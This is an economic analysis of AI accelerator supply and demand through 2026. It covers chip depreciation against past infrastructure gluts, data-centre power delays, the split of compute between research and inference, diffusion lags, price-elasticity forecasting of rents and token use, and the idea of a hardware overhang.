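| Railway track | 40 years or more | About 11 years |
| Long-distance fibre | About 25 years | At least 7 years |
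| Memory factory equipment | 5 to 7 years | About 1 year |
| Mining cards | About 5 years | Never, for mining |
| AI accelerators | 5 to 6 years, or less if better chips arrive quickly | Not yet known |

A railway shareholder who held on for 11 years still owned a line with decades of use ahead of it, but an AI accelerator would be scrap by then. If AI demand took as long to catch up as railway traffic did, the chips of 2026 would never earn back their cost, and a second generation of chips would serve the users who eventually came. The only real equivalents of the track in a data centre are the building and its power connection.

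Short hardware lives also give owners more reason to get their equipment used quickly. Unlit fibre could sit for ten years at little cost and still be as good as new, or better, since newer equipment could send more data through it. Lighting it also meant buying optical equipment for both ends, which owners would do only if prices covered the cost. Much of the surplus therefore never reached the market. An accelerator in a finished data centre is ready to use, and it loses part of its value every month it sits idle.

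The established railway companies spent 52 per cent of their receipts on running their lines in 1850, so they had little room to cut fares further. Running costs are a much smaller share of total costs in an AI data centre, so rents could fall much further before owners stopped operating.

If the US builds too many accelerators, the glut will probably be closer in length to a memory glut than to the railway glut, because old chips leave the market quickly and AI demand has been growing much faster than passenger traffic ever did. But users would get more of the surplus than they did in the 2023 memory glut, when manufacturers could save money by closing production lines.

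## What stands between installed chips and AI in use?

A glut of accelerators could give users much more AI, but only from chips that are switched on and answering their requests. The number of tokens the industry can serve is roughly

chips delivered × share running × share serving users × tokens per chip.

Suppose deliveries double the number of chips in a year, but late data centres cut the share of chips running from 80 to 60 per cent, and AI companies' research cuts the share of running chips that serve users from a half to a third. The industry can then serve only as many users as before (2 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1).

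Changes in tokens per chip usually raise AI capacity rather than limit it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year earlier. But extra capacity doesn't increase deployment if people have no use for it.

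### Chips that serve no users

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-known example of how few chips may serve users. Journalists saw investor documents that listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research at $2 billion for 2024, total computing at $6.8 billion and inference at about 26 per cent of the total.

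That share leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts them at no more than about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI used itself. Adding the full quarter would raise inference's share to 41 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the rest, a tenth of the research and training budget, went to the final training runs for models that OpenAI released. Researchers used the remainder for things like test runs, basic research and producing artificial training data.

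The newer figures don't all move in one direction.

| Company and period | Spending on computing | Share for inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Under a third |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, based on a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue. The 2026 figure comes from the company's IPO filing, as summarised by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A third of $8.9 billion is just under $3 billion, so Anthropic may have spent more on inference in those six months than in all of 2025, even though inference's share of the spending fell. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that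 the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

The leading labs don't represent the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they used two thirds of their share for research and training, that work would take up less than a third of the total. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports a claim by Positron that inference is now two thirds of all AI work. Positron sells inference hardware, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the claim could be true even if the leading labs spend most of their budgets on research.

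Some of that inference has nothing to do with chatbots or agents. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI capacity in mid-2025 ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Counts of chatbot users or tokens sold don't include this use of AI.

Labs can also move chips between research and users. In March 2025 a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* describes how OpenAI borrowed capacity from its researchers to cope. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, so moving a tenth of it from research to users would free about 228,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour. Labs can move chips the other way just as easily, so spare chips may go to researchers instead of users.

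### More chips, better models

Chips used for research can still raise AI use, but later. More chips let researchers try more ideas and train larger models. Some of those models can do jobs that earlier ones couldn't, and people start paying for them. Since OpenRouter's customers responded far more to capability than to price, this indirect effect may raise use more than cheap tokens do.

Training and releasing a model takes time. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, about nine months after the run began.

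Innovation researchers call this technology push. A law firm that starts paying once a model can check a contract properly is paying for something useful, so this differs from the claim that people use AI regardless of its usefulness. It also differs from supply push, since the firm may be paying more than full cost. Yet the firm wouldn't be a customer if somebody hadn't bought the chips before the firm wanted them.

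That makes supply and demand harder to separate. When a better model attracts new users, chip rents and use rise together, which counts as demand pull under the price-and-quantity test. People do want the AI, but earlier spending on hardware has shifted the demand we are measuring supply against, so we can't treat demand as independent of supply when we ask whether supply has overtaken it.

Users may pay well above the full cost of the chips that serve them without covering the research that attracted them. That research may still be worth paying for if it helps the lab with its next model, but rivals may also copy the result. Epoch AI notes that if most of the cost is exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce it for a fraction of the original price. Users would then benefit from AI that the first lab's investors had subsidised, and they might get it much earlier than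 their own payments could have financed it.

More hardware doesn't guarantee better models. Researchers also need ideas worth testing, and engineers can improve models without extra chips. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the data centres now under construction to bring "cheaper and smarter AI". More capacity makes AI cheaper fairly directly, but it is harder to predict how much smarter AI will become.

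### Chips waiting for power

In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was out of GPUs. By that autumn, Microsoft had the opposite problem. Tunguz quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because "I don't have warm shells to plug into." A warm shell is a building that has power and cooling and needs only the computers.

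Other companies ran into similar trouble. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late finishing a data centre. In Santa Clara, California, two new data centres of 48 megawatts each stood empty because the city's electric utility couldn't yet supply them. The shortage there was of power rather than buildings, but the effect on users was the same.

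Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips worldwide had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. So between a fifth and two fifths of the AI computing capacity sold may not yet have been available. Most of that gap comes from normal shipping and installation in an industry whose stock of chips had tripled in a year. CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, which suggests that installing chips is quick once a site is ready.

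An idle $50,000 chip loses about $830 a month if its owner writes it off over five years, and 100,000 of them lose about $83 million a month. Late buildings therefore postpone any supply push but don't prevent it.

By late 2026 builders were catching up. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that about 50 gigawatts of data centres will open in 2027, roughly as much as the world had built by 2024. They count more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses, most of them over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. Brad Gerstner, an investor, had guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would open in total.

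SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, but it lists sites, whereas Gerstner called his figure a hunch. SemiAnalysis also concedes that workers fail to turn up, suppliers deliver late, and an Oracle site in New Mexico fell behind. Smaller sites may be ready sooner. Positron told Knight that factory-built data centres can start producing tokens within 90 to 120 days once the owner has the land and the power, which are often the slow part.

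Ontiveros and colleagues think the next shortage could be of memory and processors. Nvidia's sales forecast also suggests this. The company expects to sell roughly $700 billion next year, enough to equip 18 to 28 gigawatts at $25 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt. Other companies' accelerators and ordinary servers will fill some of the remaining space, but there may still be too few chips to fill the buildings. Chip factories can't increase production quickly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

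Capital expenditure is a poor guide to what users can get this year. Part of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future sites, and part to maintaining existing ones (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

### Factories and electric motors

Once chips are running, people still have to find ways to use them. The classic study of this delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison's companies opened generating stations in London and New York in the early 1880s. By 1899, electric light had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another 20 years to reach 50 per cent.

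Productivity took even longer to respond, and accelerated in American manufacturing only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations. The growth rate of total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, was about five percentage points higher in that decade than in the one before. David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

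Factories were slow to get the full benefit of electricity because that required a different kind of building. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many of the first factories to go electric replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter single-storey buildings.

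But the old factories still worked, and their owners had already paid for them. Suppose a steam factory costs $60,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $40,000 a year to run and another $30,000 a year to pay off. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, but the owner of the steam factory would keep it, just as a cloud company keeps an old accelerator running. If cheaper electricity cut the new factory's running cost to $25,000, the owner would switch. Cheap supply can speed up adoption, but only if the saving covers the cost of switching.

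Price isn't the main obstacle for most firms that use AI today. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, or $196 a year. A day of training would cost more than that if the employee's wages were $300 a day. Halving the price of tokens would save $98 per employee a year, which is unlikely to decide whether the firm reorganises its work.

### The productivity J-curve

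Reorganisation also makes new technology look at first less productive than it is, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the accounts don't record the value of the redesign. Later the new processes let the same 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity jumps, and the accounts overstate the gain because they omit the investment that made it possible. The dip followed by the rise gives the curve its J shape.

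Counting the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software raises the estimated level of American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

If AI follows the same path, it isn't surprising that nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. But they would also see no effect if AI never helped their firms, so the J-curve can easily be used to excuse any disappointing result. The J-curve would be a more convincing explanation if firms that reported no gains were also spending heavily on retraining and redesign. The executives surveyed used AI for an hour and a half a week, which doesn't suggest that their firms were making such changes.

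### How fast is AI spreading?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They argue that methods can improve very quickly, but adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and is slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outsiders checked it.

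They also question the evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three years. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and many people who tried a chatbot used it very little. The survey behind the comparison estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

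Newer evidence weakens the second objection. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Paid use has grown too, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI links this year's demand mainly to coding and agents. Revenue at that level implies repeated use rather than one-time trials, although a small share of businesses accounts for most of it.

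Critics of the slow view also argue that agents need less reorganisation than electric motors did. A motor can't redesign a factory, but an agent can use a firm's existing programs, read the same files as its staff, and write software to connect incompatible systems. Part of the cost of reorganising should therefore fall as models improve, which was not true of electricity.

Programmers are the best evidence that AI can be useful before a company reorganises, since their work was already on computers and they can often test the results automatically. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), some of Apple's software engineers are allowed to use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over a month of working days, that limit is nearly 400 times what Ramp's median firm spends on AI per employee. It is not typical spending, but managers would be unlikely to set such a high limit if the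 tool were useful only after a reorganisation.

Other jobs are harder for agents. Somebody has to give the agent access to confidential records, check what it did and take responsibility when it is wrong. These requirements change how a firm works, even if nobody rebuilds anything. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals and much of the wider economy, but their general account fits software badly.

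### Which limit matters when

The capacity a job needs depends heavily on its type. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The total is about 20 billion a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It is 500 million a second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are more typical of long agent jobs.

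Epoch AI cites an estimate that all AI providers together processed about 5 billion input and output tokens a second. If every request had been of the shorter kind, that would include about 0.56 billion output tokens a second, or 3 per cent of what the Blackwell chips could have produced. Far more of the chips' capacity was used or unavailable, because many requests were long, many chips were doing research, and some weren't yet running. Still, chatbots alone would not have caused the shortage of 2026, whereas agents can cause one because a long job needs about 40 times as much capacity per output token.

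The obstacle therefore differs between users, and so does the effect of extra chips:

| Who | What held use back in late 2026 | Likely effect of more running chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software teams using agents | Price and availability of capacity | More use within weeks |
| AI labs | Research and users competing for chips | More of both, then better models months later |
| Most offices | Redesigning and checking work | Little until better AI makes that easier |
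| Hospitals and similar users | Proof of safety, and liability | Almost none |

High rents in November 2026 show that capacity was still scarce for the first two groups, but not that it was scarce for the other two. If chips and buildings both become plentiful, software teams will probably use the first of the surplus. After that, further price cuts will have to attract firms for which tokens are a small part of the cost of changing how they work.

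## What can hardware data tell a forecaster about the pace of deployment?

Forecasters can see chips and data centres long before anyone uses them, but they can't count future customers that early. In *AI in 2026*, the venture capitalist David Cahn estimates that an AI data centre takes about two years to build on average. A chip usually goes into use three to six months after its maker sells it. To forecast AI use, a forecaster can therefore start with capacity and then consider how demand will affect the price.

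### From chips to tokens

The capacity that serves users grows by

growth in chips × gain per chip × software gain × change in the share of chips serving users.

Chip counts alone understate growth in computing power because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the second quarter.

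At the yearly rates given earlier, computing capacity would grow 2.6 times and the agent work each unit can do would grow 1.8 times. Even if AI companies cut the share of chips serving users from a half to a third over the year, capacity for users would grow 3.1 times (2.6 × 1.8 × 2/3).

A forecaster can estimate next year's chip supply from past sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. By the end of 2025 companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about 13 million of them that year. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would add the equivalent of about 33 million H100s, bringing the total to about 2.7 times its 2025 level.

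Spending data give a similar answer. Hyperscalers' spending has been rising by about 70 per cent a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing each year. At those rates, sales of computing would grow 2.2 times in a year and the total 2.5 times. Both methods assume that past growth will continue, but growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023.

### Letting the price close the gap

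Let K be the growth in capacity for users and D the growth in demand at an unchanged price. The price has to move until people use all the capacity, so

new price ÷ old price = (D ÷ K)^(1/ε),

where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The table shows what happens if capacity triples while demand grows either a little more slowly or faster.

| Demand growth at the old price | Growth in use | Price change, elasticity 1.1 | Price change, elasticity 0.5 |
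|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | −15% | −31% |
| 4 times | 3 times | +30% | +78% |

Usage triples in both cases. As long as prices adjust and the chips are running, a forecaster can predict next year's usage without knowing demand or its elasticity. Both strongly affect the price, which determines how much companies build next.

Builders compare the token price with what a token costs to produce, so a 15 per cent fall in price needn't discourage them. If software gets 18 per cent more tokens out of each chip, the owner earns as much per hour as before. With the gains above, 1.8 times as much work per unit of computing and 30 per cent more computing per dollar, the full cost of a token would fall by about 57 per cent in a year. If the price started at full cost and token capacity tripled, builders would still recover their costs as long as demand at the old price grew at least 1.2-fold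 with a price elasticity of 1.1, or twofold with an elasticity of 0.5. Supply push would begin if demand grew more slowly than that, and Nvidia's coming price increases would raise the growth needed.

A forecaster can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate how fast demand grew. During 2025, computing capacity tripled while the one-year H100 rent fell at a rate of about 19 per cent a year, which implies that demand grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7, depending on the elasticity. Over the following year, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, but the rent rose from $1.70 an hour to $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That implies that demand grew by a factor of 3.3 to 4.4. These estimates are rough, partly because the two rents come from different indexes. They are probably also too low, since better chips reduce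 what renters will pay for an H100.

### Where the model fails

Prices don't always adjust. On-demand rents change so rarely that SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips rented out a better guide to demand. If prices stayed fixed, use in the table's slow-demand case would grow only 2.5 times, and a sixth of the capacity would stand idle. In the fast-demand case, use would still triple, but a quarter of demand would go unserved, with customers finding listings sold out or running into usage limits.

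Hardware data are more reliable for forecasting AI use during a shortage of computing capacity than during a glut. In a shortage, AI use rises with hardware supply whatever happens to prices, but in a glut it does so only if sellers cut their prices. The data are misleading in either case if chips are idle for reasons that a price cut can't fix, such as a missing power connection or incompatible software.

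The model also fails if demand falls sharply. Suppose owners triple the number of the earlier chips, which cost 40 cents an hour to run and $1.54 in full, while demand at a rent of $1.54 halves. At an elasticity of 1.1, the formula gives a rent of 30 cents, which is less than the running cost. Owners would switch chips off until the rent recovered to 40 cents. Use would then be 2.2 times its old level instead of three times, with about a quarter of the chips off. Even that is optimistic, because a fall in demand that large would probably bankrupt some of the labs that rent the chips. The elasticity also comes from much smaller price changes on a single marketplace.

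### The missing revenue

Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, made the best-known forecast that companies were building too much in *AI’s $200B Question* (September 2023). He started from the $50 billion a year that Nvidia was expected to earn from AI chips, doubled it to cover the other costs of data centres, and doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50 per cent margin. Paying back each year's spending would therefore take $200 billion of revenue. He assumed generous AI revenues of $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple and $5 billion each for six others, and still found a shortfall of more than $125 billion.

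By June 2024 the same calculation required $600 billion in revenue, and the gap was $500 billion. In Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn forecast that companies renting out chips would compete prices down to marginal cost, as airlines do, and that H100s would lose value faster than buyers expected.

The revenue gap has since grown. According to StrictlyVC, in July 2026 Cahn estimated the year's spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed to justify it at $3 trillion. Anthropic was then earning about $60 billion a year. But his forecast of chip rents has been inaccurate so far, because rents never came close to running cost.

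This comparison, like others of a year's spending with a year's revenue, overstates the gap. Spread over five years, Cahn's $200 billion is $40 billion a year, less than the total of his own revenue guesses. The revenue needed each year rises as the industry adds new chips to the old ones, so the gap is real if revenue stops growing. Spread over five years, $3 trillion is $600 billion a year, still far more than the labs earn. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen more than sixfold since the end of 2025, and the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing, so they bring in only part of the hardware's revenue.

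Cahn asked whether investors would get their money back, and that question is still open. His answer was a poor predictor of how fast people would adopt AI, because investors can cover a revenue shortfall for years while use keeps growing.

His forecast for 2026 did better on adoption, which he expected to keep rising while data centres fell behind schedule. He also thought computing would get cheaper if the new data centres opened on time. Some sites were late, but capacity still grew 2.6 times, and chip rents rose because demand grew faster.

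### The collapse that didn't come

In October 2024 Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, advised readers not to buy H100 chips, whose rent had fallen from more than $8 an hour at the height of the 2023 shortage to about $2. Cheah, whose company hosts open models, attributed the fall to a glut of capacity resold by start-ups that had signed long contracts to train their own models, then found it cheaper to adapt open ones. Rents for small clusters were falling by at least 40 per cent a year. Cheah calculated that a buyer who had paid $50,000 to install a chip would lose money if it rented for less than $1.65 an hour.

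If rents had fallen 40 per cent a year, a chip renting for $2 an hour would have rented for $1.20 by October 2025 and 72 cents by October 2026. One-year contracts were at $1.70 in October 2025, just above Cheah's break-even, and completed deals averaged $2.74 in October 2026. A buyer who ignored the advice and rented the chip out full-time at an average of $2 would have recovered about $28,000 after running costs in two years, and the chip would have had three years of expected life left.

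Cheah described the market accurately, and Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) still called it a buyers' market in March 2025. But Cheah wrongly expected the trend to continue. Demand from agents and open models later exceeded the supply of sublet chips.

### The oversupply warnings of early 2025

In February 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of US data centres and let agreements for more than a gigawatt lapse. According to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025), TD Cowen's analysts first suspected that Microsoft had too much capacity. Three days later they attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other suppliers, such as Oracle, and judged that demand for third-party data centres was roughly unchanged.

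In a March speech reported by DatacenterDynamics, Alibaba's chair, Joe Tsai, warned of "the beginning of some kind of bubble" and worried about builders who had no customers signed up. Investors were also asking whether DeepSeek's cheap model had made so much hardware unnecessary.

Other companies took the cancelled capacity within weeks. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports TD Cowen's finding that Google had stepped in abroad and Meta in the US. By that autumn Microsoft was short of buildings for its chips. It has since contracted for more than ten gigawatts, worth about $300 billion, according to SemiAnalysis, which had noticed the leasing pause in December 2024.

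The forecasters in all three episodes described the hardware correctly but underestimated demand. The model would have led to the same mistake. In October 2025, a forecaster using it who expected capacity to triple and demand to keep growing about 2.5 times would have predicted a 15 per cent fall in rents in 2026, but rents rose by about 60 per cent. The forecast of use would still have been roughly right, because it depended on capacity.

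### Will 25 or 43 gigawatts open in 2027?

Even forecasts of capacity can differ widely. SemiAnalysis forecast that 43 gigawatts of data centres would open in 2027, and Brad Gerstner responded with a guess of about 25. Ontiveros and colleagues have since raised the SemiAnalysis forecast to about 50.

They base their case on their count of about 60 gigawatts under construction worldwide and just under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed so far in 2026. The 40 largest campuses alone come close to Gerstner's total, so he would be right only if nearly all the hundreds of other advanced sites, or many of the 40, slipped into 2028.

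The best argument for a lower number is limited power supply. SemiAnalysis itself estimates that the US adds barely 15 gigawatts a year of generating capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak times, and that there will be no spare capacity by 2027. But the 43 gigawatts are worldwide, and some sites generate their own electricity. So a figure well above 25 looks likely, though 50 leaves little room for the delays that builders report.

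The dispute matters less for AI use than the gap suggests. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the 16 million or so H100 equivalents then running worldwide needed about 18 gigawatts. Suppose the total doubled to 36 gigawatts during 2026. If all the new sites were for AI, adding 43 gigawatts in 2027 instead of 25 would leave the world with about 30 per cent more capacity at the end of that year. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, the price of computing power would be about 21 per cent lower.

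But buildings add computing capacity only if there are chips to put in them. If chipmakers could equip only 32 gigawatts, completing 43 gigawatts of buildings instead of 25 would raise capacity by only 11 per cent and lower the price by 9 per cent. A forecaster should therefore estimate how many gigawatts the available chips could equip and how many gigawatts of powered buildings will be ready, and use the smaller figure.

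### Can a model predict the bust?

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, try to explain booms and busts with three equations. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI collapses. In plain terms, their model says:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

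Here b is how much supply each unit of investment adds, d is how fast supply wears out, and c is how fast investment declines. Unmet demand grows at rate r towards a ceiling u, and sales use it up at a rate that depends on α. Sales also attract new investment.

If investment adds little supply, the market settles with unmet demand at cd ÷ (αb). As b rises, that level falls, and if it falls too far the market never settles. With r, c and d all equal to one, the threshold is about 19 per cent of unmet demand's ceiling. Below it, investors keep building in response to sales that their earlier building has used up, and supply, demand and investment go through repeated booms and busts. If equipment wears out twice as fast, so that d doubles, b must be about twice as large before the cycles begin. In this model, the short life of AI chips therefore makes the market more stable.

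Roman and Bertolotti's model can't predict when an AI bust would come. It leaves out prices and construction delays, and such delays can cause a glut on their own, as in earlier hardware booms. They use the model to reproduce the pattern of trading in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and don't estimate it from AI spending. When they connect many technologies in a network, the cycles can become chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting figures eventually ruins the forecast.

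Financial tests for bubbles also have trouble with timing. Wang and Chen argue that no single test can settle whether AI is in a bubble. Some tests, for example, can detect explosive price rises but can't show that they are irrational. Even if a forecaster correctly predicted a crash in AI shares, use of AI might not fall, since telecoms customers kept buying services after the crash of 2001.

### Hardware overhang

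If companies have more chips than current AI can put to good use, a situation called a hardware overhang, a new capability could spread as quickly as people can download software, without waiting for new data centres. Growth in use would then no longer track growth in chips, and sudden deployment would be more likely.

The rise of AI agents in early 2026 is a good test case, and there was no pool of idle chips to meet it. By March rental chips had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in three months, while the world's computing capacity was growing by about a third a quarter.

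Part of the explanation is that Anthropic took over chips that others had been using. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s that xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Chips doing less valuable work can therefore act as an overhang too. A capability running on 5 per cent of the world's chips could grow tenfold before it filled half of them, but its users would have to outbid others, so rents would rise as it spread.

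An AI company doesn't have to bid for chips it already has. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That is far faster than any growth in hardware. This pace can't last long, but it shows how quickly people can adopt a useful tool when they already have the computing power and know how to use it.

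New capabilities often need a lot of computing at first, which reduces any overhang. Bengio and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics, software engineering and science owes much to letting models use more computing before they answer. The cost then falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of these rates, a capability nine times too expensive for most users at launch would be affordable a year later. At the 71 per cent annual fall in price that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, the same drop would take about 21 months.

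The evidence supports a limited kind of overhang, mostly for software work and inside the labs. A larger one could form if the data centres opening in 2027 add more capacity than demand can fill. Low rents would then mean that a new capability could spread faster than agents did in 2026, even though they would also look like a reason to forecast slow growth.

### What to watch

Chip sales help predict use, but they don't show whether supply or demand is driving it, since they rise in both cases. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs prices, taken from the same index each time. In mid-October 2026 the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53, 29 per cent above the $2.74 in completed deals, so switching from deal prices to advertised prices would look like a price rise. Advertised prices also often lag contract prices.

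The last column of the table shows how far each indicator runs ahead of AI use or behind it.

| Indicator | Under supply push | Under demand pull | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for installed chips | Falls below full cost | Stays above full cost | Contract rents move with use; advertised rents can trail |
| Share of on-demand chips rented out | Falls until owners cut prices | Stays close to 100% | Moves with use |
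| Token price | Falls faster than the cost of a token | Falls no faster than the cost of a token | Trails by weeks for open models, often longer for closed ones |
| Users' spending on AI | Grows more slowly than the cost of serving them | Keeps up with the cost of serving them | Trails by a month or more |
| Chip sales | Rise | Rise | Lead by three to six months |
| Data-centre construction starts | Keep rising after rents fall below full cost | Rise after rents do | Lead by about two years |
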